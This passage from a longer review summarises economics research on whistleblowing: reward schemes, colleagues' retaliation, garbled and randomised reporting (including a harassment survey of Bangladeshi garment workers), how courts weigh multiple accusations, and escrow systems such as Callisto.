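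Indiscriminate accusations also weaken deterrence. With a $10 million fine and the original error rates, a guilty company expects to pay $7 million if someone reports it. If employees report only guilty companies, obeying the law saves $7 million. If they report every company, an innocent company expects to pay $1 million, so obeying the law saves only $6 million.

More accurate courts are the only improvement in the model without this trade-off. If both original error rates were halved, the smallest useful reward would fall to about $271,000, and rewards could reach $4.6 million before a penalty for lying became necessary. In the published version of *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021) conclude that rewards are not viable where courts are imprecise and protection is poor, or where penalties for lying are mild.

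The last condition seems too strong as a general rule. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that American penalties for unfounded retaliation-law claims are mild or absent, and the False Claims Act has other defences against opportunists, such as barring suits that copy an earlier one or repeat allegations already made public. Whistleblowers also usually need a lawyer willing to spend years on the case, and a lawyer paid only for winning has little reason to take an invented one.

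The model also gives a reason not to require employees to report internally first. If senior managers are involved in the wrongdoing, an internal report gives them a chance to buy the employee's silence before the authorities find out.

### How colleagues treat a rewarded whistleblower

Colleagues may not want to work with a whistleblower, and neither a court nor a reward programme can make them want to. In *Who Gets Stitches?*, a University of Illinois dissertation, Sommerfeldt (2021) tested how rewards and secrecy affect this form of retaliation. He asked 227 business students to imagine installing garden sprinklers with three colleagues. One of them, David, is removed from the team after another, Kevin, reports him for misconduct. The students then decided how many of the remaining 30 hours to work with Kevin, with John, who saw nothing, and alone.

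Some participants knew that Kevin was the whistleblower and others didn't. For some, the company paid $300 for the report.

| | Hours with Kevin, the whistleblower | Hours with John | Total with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity known, no reward | 9.3 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Identity known, $300 reward | 7.8 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| Identity hidden, no reward | 10.3 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Identity hidden, $300 reward | 10.4 | 10.4 | 20.9 |

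Participants avoided a known whistleblower even though they had done nothing wrong themselves, and avoided him more if he had been paid. They rated the paid whistleblower as more selfish, which statistically accounted for the extra avoidance. A reward can therefore add to the loss it is supposed to offset, at least when colleagues know about it.

When participants didn't know who had reported David, the reward made no difference, but they spent less time with John than when they knew he wasn't the whistleblower. Sommerfeldt concludes that secrecy spreads the distrust to everyone. This looks less serious in the total hours spent with colleagues, which secrecy reduced by about one in 30 without a reward and slightly increased with one. Kevin gained most of the hours John lost. Also, 58% of participants who didn't know the whistleblower's identity gave ten hours to each option, which may reflect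 indifference more than suspicion.

Sommerfeldt ran a second experiment to deal with that problem. 156 accounting students imagined being on a larger team and chose three people, either current colleagues or outsiders, to work with on their next job. Those who knew the whistleblower's identity chose 2.4 current colleagues on average. Those who didn't know chose 1.7, and were more inclined to think that any of their colleagues might report someone in future. This is better evidence that distrust spreads, although students who wanted to avoid only the whistleblower would also have had more reason to pick outsiders when they didn't know the name.

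The participants were students making choices about imaginary colleagues, and the misconduct did not harm them. Sommerfeldt expects people to be kinder to a whistleblower who exposes something that was hurting them, and harsher to one who ends a practice they benefited from. An employee who reports a colleague for padding his hours may therefore lose less goodwill than one whose report delays a product that everyone's bonus depends on.

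## Can an organisation act on a report without exposing the person who made it?

Keeping a whistleblower's name secret protects her only if nobody can work out who she is. Suppose a police officer takes a bribe and only his patrol partner sees it. If the partner calls an anonymous line and the department opens an investigation, the officer knows who called as soon as it begins. A company's outside auditor is similarly easy to identify when a regulator questions the accounts, and so is someone in a team of three who complains about bullying.

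In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) recommend garbling when only a few people could have made a report. Garbling means deliberately adding randomness to records or interventions so that they don't reveal who reported. For example, if a police department also investigates some officers whom nobody has reported, an investigation no longer proves that the officer's partner made a report.

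*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, cites research by Kaplan and colleagues in which people were no more willing to use an anonymous channel than one that took their names. They were also no more willing to use an outside hotline with strong safeguards than an internal one with weaker safeguards. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suspect that anonymity fails because so few people usually know about the misconduct that the person who reported it can be identified. Distrust could also explain the findings, since many employees in Sussek's survey expected an anonymous report to expose them anyway.

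### A threat that costs nothing

The model has three players: an organisation, a manager who may misbehave, and a witness who always knows what the manager did. They move in this order:

1. The organisation announces how likely it is to intervene after a report, and how likely after silence.
2. The manager decides whether to misbehave. He also tells the witness in private how he will punish her if the organisation intervenes.
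3. The witness reports or stays silent.
4. The organisation intervenes, or doesn't, with the probability it announced.
5. The manager, who never sees the report, carries out his threat if there was an intervention.

An intervention could be an audit, an investigation or anything else that harms a guilty manager. He makes his threat of retaliation depend on whether an intervention occurs, because that is his only sign of what the witness did.

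Suppose the organisation acts on every report and only on reports. The manager threatens the witness with more harm than reporting is worth to her, so she stays silent and the organisation doesn't intervene. Retaliation would normally hurt him too, because he might lose a good subordinate or face a lawsuit. But he never has to carry out this threat, so he can make it as severe as he likes. The organisation receives no reports, just as it would if all its managers were honest.

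Having more witnesses doesn't solve the problem, because the manager can threaten all of them at once. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention Kenyan communities that suffered from corruption in a World Bank programme and apparently didn't report it, for fear of losing later projects.

### Intervening after silence

Let *s*₁ be the chance of an intervention after a report, *s*₀ the chance after silence, and *r* the harm that the manager threatens. The witness can expect to suffer *s*₁*r* if she reports and *s*₀*r* if she doesn't. The threat therefore deters her only by the difference:

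(*s*₁ − *s*₀)*r*

If the organisation intervenes after every report and never otherwise, the deterrent equals *r*, the harm the manager threatens, and he never has to carry out the threat if the witness stays silent. If it intervenes after half of all reports and in a quarter of cases where the witness stays silent, the deterrent falls to *r*/4. To deter her as strongly as before, he would have to threaten four times as much harm. He would also have to punish a silent witness a quarter of the time, because he can't tell whether she reported, and his threat would stop working if he didn't carry it out.

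This calculation treats the value of reporting as fixed, as it might be for someone who mainly wants a clear conscience. In the model, the witness benefits only if the organisation intervenes, so her benefit shrinks too when it acts on fewer reports. Let *v*₁ be the value to her of an intervention she asked for, and *v*₀ the value of one that happens although she stayed silent about the misconduct. She reports if

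*s*₁(*v*₁ − *r*) ≥ *s*₀(*v*₀ − *r*)

so the threat needed to silence her is

*r* = (*s*₁*v*₁ − *s*₀*v*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, *v*₁ is 4 and *v*₀ is 1. If the organisation acts on every report and only on reports, the manager needs a threat of 4. If it acts half the time after a report and a quarter of the time without one, he needs a threat of 7, which is three-quarters larger. The bigger change for him is that he has to carry out the threat a quarter of the time even when the insider stays silent.

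Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *s*₀ shows that the required threat depends only on the ratio *s*₁/*s*₀. Rates of 0.5 and 0.25 give the witness the same protection as rates of 0.1 and 0.05, because in both cases an intervention is twice as likely after a report as after silence. The higher the ratio, the more an intervention reveals about whether she reported.

### How many random interventions are enough?

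The manager will silence the witness only if he loses less by doing so than by letting her report. In the same example, he gains 5 from misconduct, loses 10 from an intervention if he is guilty, and loses 20 for each unit of harm he inflicts on the witness. He therefore lets her report whenever intervention is less than about 9.7 times as likely after a report as after silence. An organisation that intervenes after half of all reports then needs to intervene after only about 5% of silences to make misconduct unprofitable.

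That low figure depends on retaliation being expensive. If each unit of harm costs him only 1, the organisation has to intervene far more often:

| Cost to the manager per unit of harm | Interventions needed after silence, if the organisation acts on half of reports | Interventions needed after silence, if it acts on every report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 28% | 32% |

Managers can often retaliate easily, in ways such as assigning worse shifts or giving a lukewarm reference. The method's drawbacks are therefore greatest where insiders have most to fear.

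The least attractive part of the proposal is that the policy with the fewest random interventions leaves some reports unanswered. Acting on fewer reports lets the organisation intervene less often after silence without raising the ratio. But in the table's examples, leaving reports unanswered avoids few random interventions. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that a government could choose to act on every report, so that nobody suspects it of protecting wrongdoers.

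A change in British accounting oversight fits the theory. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked the accounts of listed companies, used to investigate only after a complaint. From 2005 it also examined between 180 and 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of four a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. A company investigated under the old policy had good reason to suspect its auditor, but under the new policy roughly four in five investigations would have had nothing to do with a complaint, even if every complaint led to an investigation.

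Chassang and Padró i Miquel rightly call this an anecdote. European countries were unifying their accounting standards in the same period, which could have increased complaints by itself. The totals also don't show how many complaints came from auditors.

### Getting reports before acting on more of them

An organisation that receives no reports can't tell whether its managers are honest or its witnesses are afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise it to first lower the ratio between its intervention rates after a report and after silence, until people start to report. They then advise raising both rates in proportion, for example from 30% after a report and 10% after silence to 60% and 20%. The ratio stays at 3, so each witness is as safe as before, but a guilty manager is twice as likely to face an intervention.

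Raising the rates this way also helps with a problem in the research on harassment charges, where reports could change because of fear or because of conduct. In the model, a given manager's conduct determines what his witness reports as long as the ratio stays the same, so reports can change only if conduct changes. More intervention at the same ratio never makes conduct worse in the model.

Suppose witnesses accuse 30% of managers at the lower rates and 12% at the higher ones. Then at least 18% of managers must have stopped misbehaving, even if some witnesses lie and even though the organisation has proved none of the accusations. But a count of reports under a single policy is compatible with any amount of misconduct, whether no managers misbehave or all of them do.

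The inference requires two comparable groups of managers, or one group in which nothing else has changed. It also assumes that managers and witnesses understand the rates and have adjusted to them. If a company raised its rates in January and counted reports in February, the count might only reflect confusion about the new rates.

### The costs of intervening at random

The organisation has to keep its commitment to investigate at random when no one has reported anything, even though this seems wasteful, and to sometimes take no action on a credible report, even though this seems negligent. If it quietly drops the random investigations, the chance of an investigation after a report rises relative to the chance after silence, and managers can easily silence witnesses again.

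One remedy is to add the randomness when the organisation records the report. The witness privately chooses one of two lotteries, which produce a "yes" with probability *s*₁ or *s*₀, and the organisation sees only the result. It then acts on every "yes" and ignores every "no". The people who decide whether to intervene don't know whether the witness made a report, so they aren't tempted to treat the two cases differently.

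Random interventions also cost money. If 100 honest managers each face one decision a year and an investigation costs $5,000, intervening in 5% of the cases where no one reports wastes about $25,000 a year. Intervening in 28% of them wastes about $140,000.

Intervening without a report can also harm innocent people, which makes honesty less attractive. In another of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, a manager gains 5 from misconduct, and an intervention makes him lose 10 if he is guilty and 4.5 if he is innocent. Suppose the organisation acts on 60% of reports. A manager who misbehaves and is reported expects to gain 5 and lose 6, a net loss of 1. If the organisation also intervenes in 10% of cases with no report, an honest manager whose witness stays silent expects to lose 0.45, so honesty is the better choice. At 30% he expects to lose 1.35, and misconduct becomes the better choice.

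Garbling also protects liars, because a witness with a grudge can accuse an honest manager and then point out that the investigation may have been random. And a manager who retaliates after a random investigation will punish someone who made no report.

Random investigations also protect the source only if they look like the ones prompted by reports. If an investigator asks about one falsified test on one date, the manager can guess that someone talked, however many random audits the company runs. The random audits would have to cover the same records in the same detail. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's fuller model allows for such leaks, and in it insiders still stay silent when the ratio is very high.

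Managers could also get round the system by bribing insiders to stay silent. The basic model includes only threats, which are cheaper than bribes because a manager has to pay a bribe every time it works. Random interventions make threats less attractive, so they could push some managers towards bribery.

### Hiding a "yes" in a survey

Survey researchers have used a similar idea since 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed randomised response. In one version, the respondent rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. She answers "yes" if it shows 1 or 2 and tells the truth otherwise. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal her true answer, but the researcher can estimate how many "yes" answers came from the die and subtract them from the total.

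The weakness is that she can say "no" whatever the die shows, and she has reason to if her manager has threatened everyone who answers "yes". Once frightened colleagues do the same, few innocent "yes" answers remain to hide a real one, so the next person has even more reason to say "no".

Under hard garbling, the survey system records every "yes" as "yes" but also turns a fixed share of "no" answers into "yes". Even if a manager frightens every worker into saying "no", the records will still contain "yes" answers.

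Suppose 1,000 workers answer a question about harassment and 100 of them say "yes". If the system changes 20% of the other 900 answers, it adds 180 and records 280 "yes" answers in total, or 28%. A researcher who knows the 20% rate can work backwards:

(0.28 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.10

The researcher therefore learns that 10% of workers said "yes", but not which ones. If someone obtains the records and picks a worker with a recorded "yes", there is only a 36% chance (100/280) that the worker actually said it.

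The protection weakens as more people complain. If half the workers say "yes", 83% of the recorded "yes" answers are genuine. But a manager who wanted revenge would then have to punish most of the workforce.

The random changes also make the estimate less precise. If the system decides separately for each worker, the number of changed answers will vary, and this alone gives the estimate of 10% a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. An error of that size is a serious problem if only 2% of workers say "yes". Researchers can reduce it by deciding in advance to set exactly two in every ten records to "yes", whatever those two workers say. In the example, this cuts the standard error to about half a point. But it gives workers less protection, because anyone who knows the rule and finds three "yes" answers in a block of ten can be sure that at least one is genuine.

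### Garbling in the laboratory

Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, compared these methods in laboratory experiments where fear of retaliation made people reluctant to tell the truth. Their theory predicted that hard garbling would reveal more than a direct question, but that randomised response would do no better than one, because a frightened person can ignore the die.

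Hard garbling did reveal more than direct questions. But randomised response also worked much better than predicted, apparently because participants didn't reason as strategically as the theory assumes. When they could learn from other people's experience, their behaviour moved towards the predictions. The published version, *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024), also reports that false accusations slightly but persistently distorted the estimates of how much each method helped.

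The result for randomised response matters most to an organisation that plans to ask the same questions repeatedly. Rolling a die might work well in the first survey, when few employees have thought about how to get round it, but fail in later ones, after they have discussed it with each other. Chassang and Zehnder conclude that organisations can't rely on randomised response for regular use.

### Garment workers in Bangladesh

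Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory. They worked with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 employees to find out how its managers treated workers. An earlier survey of garment workers elsewhere in the country had suggested that direct questions wouldn't reveal much. In that survey, 20% of workers said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it.

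Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute telephoned workers at two plants outside working hours. They surveyed 2,245 people, or 63% of those they tried to contact, and they couldn't reach most of the others. The researchers dropped 101 interviews because the interviewer hadn't followed the recording procedure, and one more because the worker was under 18. About 81% of the remaining 2,143 workers were women, and more than 90% of managers were men.

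The survey had three lists of acts, covering threats, physical harassment (such as hitting or tripping) and sexual harassment (from remarks to demands for sexual favours). For each list, workers gave a single "yes" or "no" to whether their line supervisor had done any of these things to them against their will in the past year, so a "yes" didn't reveal which act had occurred.

The researchers randomly varied three features of the survey:

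- **Garbling.** Some workers answered directly. For others, the system recorded two in every ten answers as "yes" regardless, and the interviewer explained this before asking.
- **Rapport.** Some interviewers first chatted with the worker about family and hobbies, following a plan.
- **Team details.** Some workers didn't have to name their production team or supervisor, which made their answers harder to trace.

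The comparison group answered directly, without the extra conversation, and gave their team details.

| | "Yes" answers in the comparison group | Change from garbling | Change from rapport | Change from leaving out team details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 points | +1.1 points | +1.0 point |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | +4.4 points | −0.9 points | +2.8 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | +4.8 points | +1.9 points | +0.5 points |

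The figures for garbling are estimates of workers' own answers, excluding the "yes" answers that the system added. All three are statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the effects of rapport or leaving out team details are.

Boudreau and colleagues estimate that garbling increased reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%. The two larger percentages are based on very few reports, since only about six people in the comparison group reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment. Comparing everyone who answered directly with everyone whose answers the system garbled gives steadier estimates, and the effects are still large. Reports of threats rose from 8.7% to 13.5%, physical harassment from 1.9% to 5.7%, and sexual harassment from 2.8% to 7.7%.

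The company's own channels would have revealed much less sexual harassment. Of the workers who said, when asked directly, that a supervisor had sexually harassed them, 68% said they had also reported it inside the factory. That is 1.9% of all workers, about a quarter of the rate in the garbled survey.

Building rapport and leaving out team details may still work, despite their weak results. The 95% confidence interval for rapport's effect on reports of sexual harassment runs from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of 5.5, so the effect could be as large as garbling's. Rapport may also have encouraged women to report and discouraged men, who were talking to female interviewers they didn't know. For all three kinds of harassment, combining garbling with rapport and no team details seemed to increase reporting by more than the sum of the separate effects, though only the result for threats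 was statistically clear. This would make sense if workers needed to trust the interviewer before they believed her explanation of garbling.

Garbling raised men's reports of threats by 12 points, compared with three for women. The estimated effects on reports of physical and sexual harassment were also larger for men, but those differences could be due to chance.

### Did workers understand the protection?

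Workers may have responded to the reassuring tone of the explanation rather than to the garbling. The script for the garbled survey included a statement that the system made it safe to report a problem. The script for direct questions didn't, although everyone had been promised confidentiality earlier.

To check whether the script had made workers more trusting in general, Boudreau and colleagues also had everyone answer directly whether the supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. If the script had done so, workers in the garbled survey should have said "yes" more often to this question too, and they didn't. But obstructing leave is a milder accusation than harassment, so fear may not have affected those answers much in either group.

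Confusion could also have caused the increases. About 9% of workers in the garbled survey got at least one of two questions about the method wrong, and they reported slightly more harassment than the rest. When the researchers counted all of these workers' harassment answers as "no", the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained clear.

Some workers might also have used the protection to accuse innocent supervisors, perhaps hoping to replace them. The factories generally require eight years of schooling for promotion to supervisor, so the researchers compared the effect of garbling on workers with and without that much schooling. The effect wasn't consistently larger among those with enough schooling to be promoted.

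A larger trial should help settle these doubts. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) report that they have already replicated the main result in a separate community survey and a pilot. They planned to survey 5,377 workers at three to five other factories, giving each group reassurances that were as similar as possible. One group would answer directly. The system would record at least 20 in every 100 answers as "yes" for a second group, and at least one in 100 for a third. They would also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, which they can check against newspaper reports, to see whether garbling leads people to report things that didn't happen. The trial's registry entry of the same name (Boudreau, 2026) gives an end date of March 2026 but no results.

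Comparing garbling rates of 20% and 1% is a demanding test of the theory. If 3% of workers say "yes", a recorded "yes" is genuine about 13% of the time with 20% garbling and 76% of the time with 1% garbling. Workers who respond to the odds should therefore be much more open at the 20% rate. If the two rates work equally well, either any doubt is enough to protect people or they are responding to something other than the odds.

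### From survey answers to action

The garment survey shows that garbling can get people to report, which is the first half of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's advice. It didn't test the second half, because the company received only overall results and took no action against individual supervisors based on the answers. Supervisors therefore had little reason to threaten workers over the survey. They might make more effort to threaten them if a recorded "yes" led to an investigation.

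Acting on individual answers would also be difficult at a garbling rate of 20%. Suppose seven members of a team answer, and the system decides separately whether to change each "no". Even if nobody complains, there is a 79% chance of at least one recorded "yes". The company could wait for several before it intervenes, but it would then miss many genuine complaints:

| Recorded "yes" answers required, out of seven | Chance of intervention if nobody complained | Chance of intervention if one worker complained |
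|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 100% |
| 2 | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 15% | 34% |
| 4 | 3% | 10% |

Every row has a serious drawback. Requiring one "yes" means investigating most innocent supervisors, and requiring four leaves a lone victim with a one-in-ten chance of any response. For evidence this noisy, Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as a training course for the supervisor, a more thorough annual review or a new team for the worker. They wouldn't dismiss anyone on this evidence. Mild measures also give a malicious worker less reason to lie, because sending a rival to a training course does little for the worker's own career.

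The number of victims each supervisor has therefore matters. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 40% of teams had at least one respondent whom a supervisor had sexually harassed, but only 8% of those teams had a second. They conclude that victims are often isolated, and that a company that waits for a second accusation will miss most cases. The same isolation would limit escrow, which holds a report unread until a condition is met, such as another report about the same person.

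But the estimate covers only about seven respondents per team, while the average team had 53 members. If 7.7% of a team that size had been sexually harassed, that would be about four people. A random sample of seven from that team would include two or more of them only 8% of the time. So the victims in the survey may have had teammates who were also harassed but whom the survey didn't reach.

A lower garbling rate would make individual answers much more useful. At 1%, an innocent supervisor with seven respondents would face only a 7% chance of a recorded "yes", and the company could act on every "yes" without missing a genuine complaint. An intervention would then be about 15 times as likely after a complaint as after none. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example, a manager would prefer to silence the witness if that ratio exceeded 9.7. A garbling rate of 2% would lower the ratio to about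 7.6, but the company would then intervene against 13% of innocent supervisors.

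## Are several accusations more convincing than one?

A single accusation is often one person's word against another's, so organisations tend to take a second one as strong confirmation. How much the second accusation adds depends on why the two people spoke up.

In the simplest case, insiders decide independently whether to report. In the earlier hypothetical, the recipient initially sees a 10% chance of guilt, and an insider reports in 30% of guilty cases and 2% of innocent ones. If each case has two such insiders, then in 10,000 cases both report in 90 of the 1,000 guilty ones (0.3 × 0.3) and about four of the 9,000 innocent ones (0.02 × 0.02). Two reports therefore raise the estimated chance of guilt to 96%. If only one insider reports, it rises to 54%. That is less than the 63% when a case's only insider reports, because the other insider's silence counts in favour of the accused.

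But if the second insider copies the first, the second report adds no evidence, and the belief stays at 63%. Economists have found less obvious reasons why reports may not be independent, even when the witnesses never speak to each other.

### Adding accusations together

Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a manager harassed one employee and an independent 80% chance that he harassed another. The chance that he harassed at least one of them is 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). A court that requires 90% certainty about a specific offence would acquit him of both, although it would convict someone facing a single accusation that was 91% likely to be true. The legal scholars Harel and Porat have argued for convicting on the combined probability in such cases. Employers often do something similar when they dismiss a person after several complaints.

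In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2021) object that this calculation takes the accusations as given, although the rule for judging them affects who offends and who accuses. In their model, a manager has two chances to commit an offence, each witnessed by a different person. The witnesses decide separately whether to accuse him. They want offenders punished, but they may also like the manager or hold a grudge against him. An accuser suffers retaliation, which is worse if the judge acquits. The penalty for a conviction is much larger than the manager's gain from an offence.

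If the judge convicts on the combined probability, the following happens:

1. The judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse the manager. If one accusation could be enough, two would make conviction certain, and the severe penalty would deter every offence. But the judge would then know that all accusations were false and would never convict, so this can't be a stable outcome.
2. The manager commits at most one offence, because one accusation can't convict him and two can.
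3. A witness who sees an offence infers that the other witness saw nothing and will probably stay silent. Her own accusation would then fail and expose her to the worst retaliation.
4. A witness who sees nothing thinks the other may have seen an offence. If he has a grudge, he has more reason to expect that a false accusation will succeed.

Suppose a failed accusation costs the accuser $50,000 in retaliation and a successful one costs nothing. If *x* is the chance that the other witness also accuses, and *B* is what a conviction is worth to the first, accusing pays when

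*xB* > (1 − *x*) × $50,000

Suppose that witnesses accuse 60% of the time after seeing an offence and 20% of the time after seeing nothing. For the witness who saw the offence, *x* is 20%, so she will accuse only if a conviction is worth more than $200,000 to her. The witness who saw nothing might think there is a 50% chance that the other saw an offence. His *x* is then 40%, so a conviction has to be worth only $75,000 to him.

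Honest witnesses will therefore accuse less than 60% of the time and dishonest ones more than 20%. As the two rates converge, the judge learns less from two accusations. Offending also adds less to the manager's risk of conviction, so the severe penalty deters him less.

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows that as the penalty grows, reports become almost uninformative and the chance that the manager offends approaches the certainty the judge requires. A judge who needs to be 90% sure but learns almost nothing from the accusations can convict only if about 90% of such managers are guilty to begin with.

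With only one witness, the model gives the opposite result. A harsher penalty makes her report more informative and offences rarer, although the model leaves out the threats that managers can use to silence a single witness. The latest version, *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* (Pei and Strulovici, 2024), shows that with three or more witnesses and a severe enough penalty, the judge convicts only if all of them accuse. In a 2020 version, Pei and Strulovici also found that adding witnesses makes their combined reports less informative, even though each witness accuses more often.

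### Which assumptions matter most

The result holds only if the penalty is severe and retaliation is worse after an acquittal than after a conviction. If retaliation were equally bad either way, witnesses would have no reason to care what others did. Both conditions seem realistic when the accused is senior, because a conviction could end their career and an acquittal would leave them with the power to retaliate.

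It is less clear that offenders hold back to avoid a second accuser. Pei and Strulovici's result still holds if some managers never offend and a small enough share offend at every opportunity. Serial offenders then benefit from being rare, because each victim assumes the manager probably left the others alone.

In the model, each witness also observes a different offence. If three engineers see the same falsified safety test, each knows that the others saw it too, so one person's knowledge no longer makes another's less likely. They may still wait for each other to report, but honest witnesses now have more reason than dishonest ones to expect support. The result therefore applies better to private harassment or bribery than to wrongdoing that a whole team can see.

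### Separate judgments and lighter penalties

One remedy is to judge each accusation separately. In the model, a second accusation then adds as much to the chance of conviction as the first did. The manager no longer has a special reason to stop at one offence, so a witness who sees an offence learns nothing about what the other witness saw. Reports become more informative, but some managers now offend twice.

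The 2020 version favoured separate judgment, while the 2021 version found that either rule can be better. Pei and Strulovici calculated the fewest offences possible under a limit on the share of convictions that are wrongful. The answer depends on how many times likelier a witness is to accuse after seeing an offence than after seeing nothing, when the judge treats accusations separately. Their formula gives these results for a limit of 10%:

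| Rule | Accusation rate after an offence, relative to after none | Managers who offend | Managers who offend twice | Offences per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict only if both accuse | Any | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Judge separately | 15 to 1 | 49% | 8% | 0.58 |
| Judge separately | 4 to 1 | 75% | 25% | 1.00 |

The offence rates are so high because every manager in this version would offend if they stood to gain, so the comparison between the rules is more useful than the rates themselves. Separate judgment leads to fewer offences if the ratio is above 5.5, or above 10.5 if wrongful convictions are limited to 5%. It works best where few people have a motive to lie. It is also fairer in one respect, because requiring both witnesses to accuse makes an innocent manager almost as likely to be convicted as a guilty one.

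But judging each accusation separately can seem unfair in individual cases. The manager with a 96% chance of having harassed somebody goes unpunished, while the one with a 91% chance of having committed a single offence is punished. An employer would find that hard to defend to its staff.

A lighter penalty can also help. If it is light enough, one accusation may lead to a conviction while some managers still offend. A second accusation then adds less risk than the first, so a manager who has offended once has less reason to stop. Victims can therefore expect that there are others, which makes them more willing to accuse. Fewer managers offend, but those who do have more victims. Pei and Strulovici think this remedy suits minor offences best.

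The 2019 version also suggests that an organisation could reward a lone accuser to offset the retaliation after an acquittal, but the accuser and the accused might then collude to share the money. It also suggests putting fewer people under each manager, because the problem grows with the number of potential witnesses.

### Repeat offenders and late accusers

*Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) makes the opposite assumption, that a person who has offended once is likely to do so again. A victim then has more reason than a liar to expect support from someone else. In the $50,000 example, suppose a victim thinks there is a 90% chance that the other person is also a victim, while a liar thinks there is a 10% chance. If the accusation rates are still 60% and 20%, a conviction must be worth about $39,000 to the victim for her to accuse, and about $158,000 to the liar. Under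 this assumption, requiring a second accusation discourages liars more than victims.

Lee and Suen mainly study the timing of accusations. In their model, the authorities act only after two accusations, and each person can accuse immediately or wait to see whether someone else does. A person who waits avoids being harmed for an accusation that achieves nothing. But going first can prompt another person to come forward, and this matters more to victims than to false accusers because a victim is more likely to be one of several.

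In one of their examples, a victim sees a 30% chance that there is another victim, and a potential liar sees a 10% chance that there is another liar. Victims are then willing to go first 22% of the time and liars 8%. Suppose the recipient starts with a 25% suspicion, and that a guilty person is as likely to have a victim as an innocent one is to have a potential false accuser. The model implies the following beliefs:

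| Accusations | Belief in guilt |
|---|---|
| One, made promptly | 44% |
| Two, both made promptly | 73% |
| Two, one prompt and one delayed | 69% |

Lee and Suen conclude that the public is right to be more sceptical of delayed accusations, because liars are more likely to wait for someone else to go first. In this example, the delay makes little difference. A late second accusation still raises the belief from 44% to 69%. Victims may also wait until they have left the company, when the risk of retaliation can be much lower.

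Authorities can also cause delay by demanding more accusers. The first person to accuse the American football coach Jerry Sandusky of child abuse came forward in 2008. According to Lee and Suen, the state attorney general told the accuser that more victims were needed. The police arrested Sandusky only after a second report, made in 2010, about an incident many years earlier.

The two models disagree mainly about whether offenders hold back or offend repeatedly. For sexual offences, Lee and Suen cite a 1982 study in which most offenders had more than one conviction for sexual assault and admitted to many other crimes. This supports their assumption, but convicted people aren't typical of all offenders, because frequent offenders have more chances of being caught. A careful manager who stops after one victim may never appear in such data. Pei and Strulovici's model could also fit calculated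 fraud better than compulsive sexual offences.

### Waiting for somebody else

Many people may suffer the same misconduct and all stay silent. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, model people who don't know whether others will also report, which would confirm a pattern of behaviour. In this model, people report too little only when misconduct is widespread.

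Suppose a manager has harassed ten employees, and the company will act if at least three report him. Each victim will report if she sees at least a 50% chance that two or more of the other nine will do so. If she thinks each of the others has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance of enough support is 23%, so she stays silent. If she thinks each has a 30% chance, the chance of enough support is 80%, so she reports. Every victim reasons the same way, so all ten could report or all ten could stay silent, depending on what they expect of each other.

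This is one way the #MeToo movement could have increased reporting without making retaliation milder. Once victims heard that many others had similar experiences, they had more reason to expect support. Cheng and Hsiaw also find that making penalties respond more strongly to reports helps, though such measures can fail or backfire. For example, managers who fear accusations may avoid mentoring junior staff. Victims can also solve the problem by accusing someone together, much as AI staff have signed joint letters, but they first have to find each other, which can be risky.

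### How escrow works

Escrow lets people find each other without speaking. Ayres and Unkovic proposed it for allegations of this kind in 2012, and the American non-profit Callisto built a version for sexual assault on university campuses. It works as follows:

1. A student writes a report that names the person she accuses, and chooses the "match" option.
2. The system holds the report. The university can't see it, and neither can other students.
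3. If another student names the same person, the system releases both reports to the university.
4. The university decides whether to investigate. If nobody else names that person, it never learns of the first report.

Students could also use Callisto to report directly to the university. Eight universities had adopted the system by late 2017, but this does not show whether more victims came forward. Journalists sometimes gather accusations in a similar way. The New York Times collected allegations from several women before it published its story about the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017, so none of them had to accuse him publicly alone.

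An employer could give the same job to an ombudsman, who would keep reports secret until enough of them were about the same employee. Brandeis International Business School calls this arrangement a "holding tank".

Escrow reduces the risk of going first. In the $50,000 example, a victim no longer loses anything if the other witness stays silent, because the accused never hears about her report. She may still face retaliation after a match, but she will have support by then.

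### What escrow does to credibility

The same protection makes lying safer. In another 2020 draft, Pei and Strulovici warn that revealing reports only after both witnesses accuse would lead to false accusations instead of missed offences. In their model, some risk of retaliation can make reports more informative because it deters people who would otherwise accuse on a whim.

Lee and Suen reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Outside escrow, victims are more willing than liars to go first, which makes an accusation more credible. Escrow removes the need to go first, so in their model every victim and every liar files immediately. With the numbers from their example, escrow raises the chance that both people in a pair eventually report from 40% to 100% for victims and from 16% to 100% for liars. Two matching reports in escrow then raise a 25% suspicion only to 50%, compared with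 73% for two prompt accusations made openly.

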